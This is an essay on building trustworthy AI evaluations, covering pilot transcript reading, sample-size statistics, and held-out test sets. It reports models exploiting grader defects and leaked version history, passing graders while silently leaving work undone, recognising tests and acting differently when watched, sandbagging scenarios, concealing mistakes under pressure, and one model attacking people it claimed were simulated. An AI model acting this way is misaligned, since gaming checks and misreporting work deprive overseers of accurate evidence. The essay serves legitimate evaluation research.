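Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested a newer model on a data analysis evaluation, and it appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is a sensible habit in general, but here it also let the model avoid a defect in the evaluation software. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

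The story comes from Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an account of a talk Buleandra gave at the company's conference. Arize sells tools for inspecting transcripts, so it has a commercial interest in the story's conclusion. The account also doesn't say what the defect was or how much of the nine points remained after it was fixed. But the mechanism is plausible. The defect was in the evaluation both models took, but only one model had a habit that avoided it, so running two models on the same faulty evaluation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

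Other false gains come from information that the model shouldn't have had. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code's version history, which still contained work from previous attempts. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its reviewers judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, which suggested that the model had seen the release notes in training.

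That case also shows that checking only the tasks every model fails can miss broken ones, because a model that has memorized the expected answer can pass a broken task.

An automatic grader can also accept unfinished work. When OpenAI tested o1 and related models on AI research engineering tasks, the models occasionally passed the grader on two of the main tasks. Staff read every passing transcript and found that the models had left major parts of each task undone without saying so. In several attempts, for instance, a model had used an easier language model than the one specified. OpenAI rejected all of the passes on these two tasks.

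All of these errors occur in attempts counted as successes. METR's guidelines list two warning signs that help to choose which successes to read first: any success on a very hard task, and scores that vary widely between attempts at the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.

### Models that recognise the test

A propensity evaluation can give a misleading result even when the tools and the grader work perfectly. For example, a model that believes it is being tested for honesty may be more honest than usual.

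Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025) documented the problem in evaluations that Apollo was already using. In one, the model takes a ten-question test and comes across a document in which its developers say they hope it does badly and will make it unlearn what it knows if it does too well. Apollo was testing whether the model would sandbag, or underperform on purpose. It had another language model search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, and found them in up to 33% of runs in one version. Sonnet 3.7 sometimes described the exact purpose, which was to test whether it would give wrong answers to avoid a stated consequence. Apollo thinks this very likely affected the model's behaviour.

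Apollo calls its investigation preliminary and checked the search against only a small number of human labels. It also treats the count as a lower bound, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Later figures suggest that models can recognize tests far more often than they disclose it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

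The highest figure comes from UK AISI's pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a summary of AISI's findings by a Chinese technology news site, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

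It is tempting to read these numbers as a rise from 33% to 96% in under two years, but they measure different things:

| Model | What the figure counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Runs of one sandbagging test in which it mentioned being evaluated | Up to 33% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations it correctly identified | 80% | IAPS |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed its awareness | 2.3% | IAPS |
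| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Runs in which it considered whether it was under evaluation | 96% | 凤凰网科技 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which a belief that it was in a test appeared to shape a choice | 43% | cheema |

A model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it, so the 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 thought it was in a test nearly every time. The 43% comes from Anthropic's own audit, in which an investigator examined the model's internal workings as well as its words. The comparable figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of that audit, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

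In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they induced it. If this holds generally, good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The same discount shouldn't apply to bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that had tried to attack real people during a cyber evaluation. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure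 even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

In a pilot, a model's remarks about being tested can help evaluators find the unrealistic details that gave the test away, such as a memo that no company would leave where the model could find it. But if they edit the scenario until the remarks stop, the model may still suspect a test without mentioning it. To find out whether suspicion affects the model's behavior, they could run the same tasks with stronger and weaker hints of a test and compare the results.

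## What a small pilot cannot show

Many of the faults in the previous section were common enough that someone reading ten transcripts would probably have seen them. A pilot can easily miss a rarer fault, and the chance of missing it is simple to calculate.

### Rare faults

Suppose a fault appears in each attempt with probability p, independently of the other attempts. The probability that it appears in none of a pilot's n attempts is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

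| Share of attempts with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 10 transcripts | In 20 transcripts | Transcripts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 2,995 |

The last column comes from setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n, which gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Some medical researchers choose the size of a questionnaire pilot in the same way. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey in Palestine, calculated that its pilot needed 59 people for a 95% chance of discovering any problem with a probability of 5%, and left the pilot answers out of its results.

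The reader also has to notice the fault. If a fault appears in 5% of transcripts and the reader overlooks half the instances, they need to read 119 transcripts for the same 95% chance of noticing it at least once.

The absence of a rare event is easy to mistake for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how models respond when a tool occasionally fails at random. At the three lowest failure rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 batches of trials contained a failure, so the models had nothing to respond to. Each batch had only 50 trials, and even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch that size has a 95% chance of containing no failures. On a chart, the result looks just like an effect that fades to nothing as failures become rarer.

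The figures in the table overstate a pilot's chance of catching faults that are concentrated in particular tasks or models. Suppose 1 task in 20 lacks a file it needs, which spoils every attempt at that task. A pilot that makes 60 attempts at 60 different tasks has a 95% chance of including a broken one. With 5 attempts at each of 12 tasks, the chance falls to 46%, and with 20 attempts at each of 3 tasks it is only 14%, because repeating a sound task can't reveal that another is broken. Similarly, if only one of six models refuses to take part, a pilot with two randomly chosen models has a one in three chance of including it, no matter how many attempts each makes.

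Trying many tasks once each is better for finding faults than trying a few tasks repeatedly. The sample should include tasks from every source, format and tool, and every model should attempt a few of them. The models can attempt different tasks, since a pilot doesn't need to compare models. It also makes sense to add the oddest tasks, such as the one with the longest instructions or the largest files. Adding them makes the pilot's score even less representative, but a small pilot can't produce a precise score anyway.

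### Imprecise scores

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. If a model passes a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the margin is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 tasks, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000.

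This formula works poorly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller samples. If a model passes all 20 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if its success rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method that is more accurate on small samples. The Wilson interval for 20 passes out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

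In the hypothetical coding-agent pilot, 15 of 20 reports were honest, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 53% to 89% for the rate of honest reports. Even this interval is too narrow, because two models attempted the same ten tasks, so the 20 attempts weren't independent.

If a model misbehaves in none of 20 attempts, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance that all 20 attempts would be clean. For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation to this upper bound.

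Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, with no harm observed, should shift the odds between two possible rates of harm. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate, but by only 1.3 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%. By the same formula, a clean pilot of 20 attempts shifts the odds in favour of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of just 1.1.

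### Choosing the size of the full run

Evaluators who want to compare two models should first decide on the smallest difference that would matter to them. If both models answer the same questions, Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

In this formula, d is the difference to detect, and V is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Miller's example, with V = 1/9 and d = 3 percentage points, requires 969 questions.

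That example assumes that a model's score on a question doesn't vary between attempts. In another of Miller's examples, where models pass or fail partly by luck, V rises to 4/9 with one attempt per question, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,900 questions. Ten attempts per question reduce that to about 1,260 questions but raise the total from 3,900 attempts per model to 12,600. More attempts per question are therefore mainly useful when good questions are scarce.

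Related questions reduce precision further. Miller found that accounting for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

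Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per source and ρ measures how similar the results within a source are. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. With ten variants per template, the design effect is about 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants of the same templates would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

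A pilot large enough to find a broken tool is usually too small to estimate ρ and V. When Qiu used 6 source questions to predict how much concentrating the problems would raise the standard deviation, the errors mostly ranged from −38% to +20%. With 15 or more, they stayed between −12% and +16%, and Qiu recommends at least 15 sources with several problems from each. That pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was supposed to plan, so it is worth running only if evaluators can reuse the estimate.

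Using earlier results on the same benchmark is much cheaper than running a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, public results from three earlier systems predicted the effect for a typical new system with a median error of 1%. For an evaluation with no earlier results, it seems sensible to plan for a 50% success rate, the worst case for precision, and to draw on as many sources as possible.

### Fitting the design to the pilot

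A larger full run won't fix a test that the evaluators have adapted to the answers they saw in the pilot. Apollo Research distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking. In red-teaming, people interact with a model and try hard to find a particular behaviour, which can show that the behaviour exists but not how likely it is in ordinary use. Benchmarking estimates how likely a behaviour is on a certain dataset. Apollo advises using the model as little as possible when designing a benchmark, which seems to conflict with its own "measure something and iterate" recipe. It acknowledges, though, that evaluations often mix red-teaming and benchmarking.

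Imagine a team that wants to know how often a model acting as an office assistant hides its mistakes from its user. In 20 pilot attempts, the model admits every mistake. The team decides the scenario is too gentle and makes the user angry, then adds a threat to replace the model, then an instruction to keep the customer happy no matter what. In the eighth version, the model hides its mistake in 12 of 20 attempts. The team runs this version on 1,000 tasks and reports a rate of 58%, plus or minus 3 points.

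The tools, the grader and the sample size are all fine, and 58% is a good estimate of how often the model hides mistakes in version eight. The result is useful for red-teaming because it shows what kind of pressure leads to concealment. But it doesn't measure how often the model hides mistakes in general, because the team chose version eight for producing the behaviour. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison with other models. A second model might look more honest on these prompts only because nobody spent eight rounds looking for its weak points.

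Chance can also make a change look as if it had an effect when it had none. Suppose a pilot tests eight versions of an evaluation, with 20 attempts per version, and the model's true rate of hiding its mistakes is 10% in all of them. There is still a 68% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 20% or higher.

The two pieces of advice seem compatible if evaluators consider why they are making a change. Evaluators who install a missing program are repairing the test, whatever happens to the score, but those who make the user angrier because the model behaved too well are trying to get a particular result.

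Capability evaluations aim to find out what a model can do at its best, so they require some search for better ways to elicit its performance. The UK AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. To allow for this search, METR uses a development set and a held-out test set. Evaluators keep improving the agent on the development set until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep emerging.

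METR looks for signs that evaluators have overfitted the agent to the development set. One sign is a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, especially if the agent also fails in different ways on the two. The evaluators should then run a less heavily adapted agent on the test set to see whether the adaptation did harm. The written reasons for each failure, which an outsider can check, also help guard against selective reruns. In its own research, METR used new tasks that hadn't influenced its scaffold to measure the gains from better elicitation.

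The International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests starting with a split of 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. With 500 tasks, that leaves 100 to 150 for the score, which gives a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The Network says a large evaluation can use a smaller share for tuning. If the evaluators only want to fix faults, 50 tasks may be enough, and the other 450 give a margin of about 5 points.

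The two sets must not share sources. Qiu first split the mathematics templates separately within each difficulty level, and later noticed that the levels were versions of the same 100 questions, so most of the pilot's original questions were also in the supposedly separate set.

A test set protects against lucky results and against fitting the agent to particular tasks. It wouldn't have helped the office assistant team, because version eight would probably score about 58% on new tasks with the same angry user and threats. For a propensity evaluation, it would be better to hold out whole scenarios written by someone who hasn't seen the pilot transcripts. The team could also report the rates for all eight versions.

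### Striking transcripts as evidence

Version eight would also produce some memorable transcripts, perhaps with the model reasoning in plain English about how to conceal its error. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, warns against basing strong claims on such examples alone. It compares studies of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want a system to have, with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s.

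A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected feats like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind to persuade the worker. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, and to include control conditions.

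Apollo defends red-teaming as a way to support a more modest claim, that a behaviour can happen. A single instance is enough to show this, and it may be worth knowing if the behaviour is dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues answer this objection with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and one call isn't enough to tell which.

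How much a single instance shows depends largely on whether the claim is about a capability or a tendency. If a model breaks into a well-defended test server once, without help or a leaked answer, that is strong evidence that it has the ability. One lie is much weaker evidence of how often a model lies, but it is still useful. By Kaur's formula, one instance in 20 attempts nearly doubles the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. A pilot with no instances shifts the odds far less, in the other direction. But Kaur points out that a procedure that elicits harm equally often from safe and unsafe models can't distinguish them. If version eight would make almost any model hide its mistakes, its transcripts are weak evidence about this particular model.

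A striking transcript from a pilot is therefore a good reason to run another experiment. Evaluators can repeat the same task 50 times and count how often the behavior appears, then remove the pressure and count again. They can also try a harmless version of the same conflict, such as the one Summerfield and colleagues imagine, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If the model wavers just as much in this version, the sinister details of the original scenario probably explain little of its behavior.

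### Checks during and after the full run

A fault that affects 1% of attempts has an 82% chance of not appearing in a pilot of 20, but it would appear about 150 times in a full run of 15,000. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to keep debugging while the evaluation runs. They could pause after the first few hundred attempts and compare the rates of crashes, refusals, empty answers and attempts that hit a limit for each model and each group of tasks. A sudden difference between models is worth investigating before spending the rest of the money.

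Automated scanners can search every transcript for known faults. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends them particularly for agents on long tasks, where people can't keep up with the reading. To find unknown faults, people still need to read a random sample that includes successes. If they read 59 randomly chosen transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that faults they would recognise affect fewer than about 5% of attempts. This limit applies to the run as a whole, so checking for faults confined to one model requires a separate sample from each model.

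A language model that grades answers should be examined as carefully as the models being tested. The International Network recommends keeping the grader's records and checking its verdicts against human judgement on a representative sample.

After the run, METR asks evaluators to read every test-set attempt that scored below the maximum. It is stricter about discarding successes, because a developer might want to make a dangerous model look weak. Evaluators may alter a task and rerun it only if the code has a clear bug or people who retry the task find it much easier than before. They may exclude a task as memorised only with specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team tests this by trying to raise the score.
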